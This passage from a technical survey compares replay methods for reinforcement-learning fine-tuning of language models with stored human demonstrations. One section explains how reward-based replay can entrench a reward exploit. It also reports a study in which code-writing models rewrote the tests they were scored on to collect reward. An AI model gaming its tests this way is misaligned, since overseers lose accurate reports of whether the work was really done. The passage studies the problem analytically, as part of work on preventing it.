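Replay reduces the amount of sampling needed by reusing answers from an earlier version of the model. The program can store or compute the probability that version gave each answer, which provides the denominator of the importance ratio that is missing for human text.

*ExGRPO* keeps only correct answers to mathematics problems, and it removes a problem once the model solves it in every rollout. It samples problems with a success rate near one half slightly more often than others. The sampling weight follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a success rate of one in eight still gets 93 percent of the maximum weight. Among the stored answers to a problem, it picks the one with the lowest entropy under the current model. This answer joins a group of fresh rollouts, and its gradient depends on its advantage and its importance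 ratio, which is reshaped much as in LUFFY.

Across five models, *ExGRPO* scored on average 3.5 points higher on mathematics and 7.6 points higher on other reasoning tasks than training on fresh rollouts alone. It also kept training stable for Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when trained only on fresh rollouts.

*RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stores wrong answers as well as right ones. It can retrieve all past answers to a prompt, the most recent, those with the highest rewards, or a set whose rewards vary the most. The main experiments used the most recent answers for base models and the highest-reward answers for instruction-tuned models. *RePO* weights each stored answer by its importance ratio and by an advantage calculated among the stored answers only.

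With eight fresh and eight stored answers per prompt, and advantages calculated separately for each set, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5 for GRPO without replay. Calculating advantages over all sixteen answers together lowered the average to 27.2. A plausible reason is that high-scoring stored answers raise the mean, so the update makes too many fresh ones less likely. However, *RLEP* (2025), which replays successful answers, also calculates advantages over the combined group, so pooling may not always be harmful.

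The largest gain reported for RePO overstates the benefit of replay. Replay raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 17.4 to 35.8, but the model reached 30.9 without replay when trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes some of the normalisation. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the score by only another 1.3 points.

*MIGRATE* (Phan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to search for the solution to a single problem. Each group contains fresh rollouts, random picks from the best answers so far, and new variations that the model writes after seeing those answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean.

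They tested it on a game in which the model must find a hidden word, using scores for how close each guess is in meaning. With 1,000 guesses, a three-billion-parameter Llama model found the word in 10.0 percent of games with GRPO, 12.7 percent when the groups also included its best past guesses, and 71.3 percent with the full method. The 2.7-point gain from replay alone is within the variation between runs. Prompting for variations without any training found the word in 45.3 percent of games. Phan and colleagues warn that reusing only the best answers can trap the search near a solution that is good but not the best.

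### How replay can entrench an exploit

Choosing past answers by their reward makes that trap worse when the reward is faulty. Suppose a model finds an exploit once in 1,000 answers. Only about one in 125 groups of eight answers will contain it, so ordinary GRPO rarely reinforces it at first. But if the program stores the exploit as the best answer to a prompt, it can add it to every later group for that prompt. If the exploit gets a reward of 1 and the other seven answers are honest and get 0.5 each, the exploit's advantage is +2.65 each time.

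The importance ratio doesn't remove this bias, because it doesn't correct for the program's preference for high-scoring answers. As the exploit becomes more likely, its ratio rises above 1 and increases its weight until clipping takes effect. RePO's separate advantages do set one limit, because the retrieved answers' advantages are all zero once every retrieved answer is an exploit with the same reward.

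*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained models to write code and gave them write access to the tests. A program that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3, whether the models had solved the problem or rewritten the tests. Their early rewrites mostly failed because their own code couldn't pass the rewritten tests. The models then tried to solve the problems instead, earned too little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests with a different strategy. The experiment did not involve replay, but a replay buffer that selects by reward would store a successful rewrite as readily as a correct solution.

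The same problem occurs in a milder form with correct answers. *ExGRPO* describes a "snowball effect", in which repeatedly replaying correct answers reached by faulty reasoning teaches the model that reasoning. In one case, the model began to put invalid blocks of code into its solutions to mathematics problems, a habit *ExGRPO* traces to high-entropy answers in the buffer. Choosing low-entropy answers helped, because correct answers with sound reasoning tended to have lower entropy. It might not help against a well-practised exploit, which the model could also write with low entropy.

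Unlike a replayed sample, a human sample doesn't come from the model, and its author usually wrote it without knowing about the scorer, so nothing has selected it for exploiting the scorer's flaws. That advantage disappears if the developer keeps only the human texts that score best.

Past answers also can't include a success the model has never had. If every attempt at a problem has failed, *ExGRPO* has nothing to replay, while a human solution can still provide a direction. After a collapse, good answers from before it could serve the same purpose, but the usual ratio would give them too little weight. If an answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.0001, the ratio reduces its weight to about 1/3,000. Li, Zhou and colleagues consider this fading useful because it keeps old answers from undoing the model's progress. Teacher forcing on the stored answer would avoid the fading. *RLEP*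 comes close to teacher forcing because it measures the ratio from the model at the start of each step, so the ratio begins at 1.

### Demonstrations kept in a buffer

The methods most similar to the mixed update come from games and robotics, where researchers stored human demonstrations and reused them throughout training. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues trained a network to play Atari games this way in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It can learn these estimates from anyone's actions without knowing how probable those actions were, so the missing denominator is not a problem.

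The network first trains on the demonstrations alone. It then starts to play, and its own experience goes into the same buffer. New experience eventually overwrites old, but the demonstrations stay permanently. The program samples items more often when the network's estimate for them was further off, and it gives demonstrations an extra bonus. The proportion of human data therefore changes during training without a fixed schedule.

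Demonstrations also receive an additional loss:

$$\max_a \left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the human's action, and the margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for all others. If the human's action has a value of 5.0 and the best alternative 5.3, the loss is $5.3 + 0.8 - 5.0 = 1.1$. The loss reaches zero once the value of the human's action is at least 0.8 above that of every alternative. Teacher forcing, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of the human text until it is 1. The method outscored its best demonstration in 14 of 42 games, so keeping the demonstrations permanently did not limit it to their level.

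Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, used a policy gradient to control a simulated robot hand. Their method, demonstration-augmented policy gradient (DAPG), starts with imitation and then follows

$$\sum_{(s,a) \in \text{rollouts}} A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \sum_{(s,a) \in D} \lambda_0 \lambda_1^k \left(\max A\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

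where $k$ counts the training iterations and $\max A$ is the largest advantage among the current rollouts. With $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.95$, a demonstrated action starts with a tenth of the best rollout action's weight. After 50 iterations, it has less than a hundredth. The reasoning is that demonstrations help most at the start and later hold back a policy that has become better than they are.

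This is weighted teacher forcing with a different rule for the weight. Tying the weight to the best rollout would keep it from turning negative or growing without limit when the rollouts score nearly alike, which are two hazards of human-reference injection. Under GRPO, though, the weight would be zero whenever all rollouts tie, which is when a human sample is most useful. The decay also removes the restraint on exploits that appear late in training. Human-reference injection used a rising schedule instead.

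The table compares the texts a developer can add to a language model's updates. Demonstrations in a buffer count as human samples if people provided them.

| | Human samples | Pretraining text | The model's past answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | People's answers to the training prompts | General text, mostly from the web | Earlier versions of the model |
| Weight | Fixed, scheduled or based on reward | A constant, $\gamma$ | Advantage, usually times an importance ratio |
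| Staleness | Off-policy from the start; the model may come to write better answers | Doesn't depend on the model's progress | Close to the current model at first, then increasingly out of date |
| What it protects | The probability of human-like answers to those prompts | General abilities that the reward doesn't measure | Rare successes that the model has already had |
| How it fails | Too little weight against a profitable exploit; a negative weight if the scorer underrates the text | Leaves exploits on the training prompts alone; can restore faults of web text | Entrenches exploits and faulty reasoning; offers nothing where the model has never succeeded |
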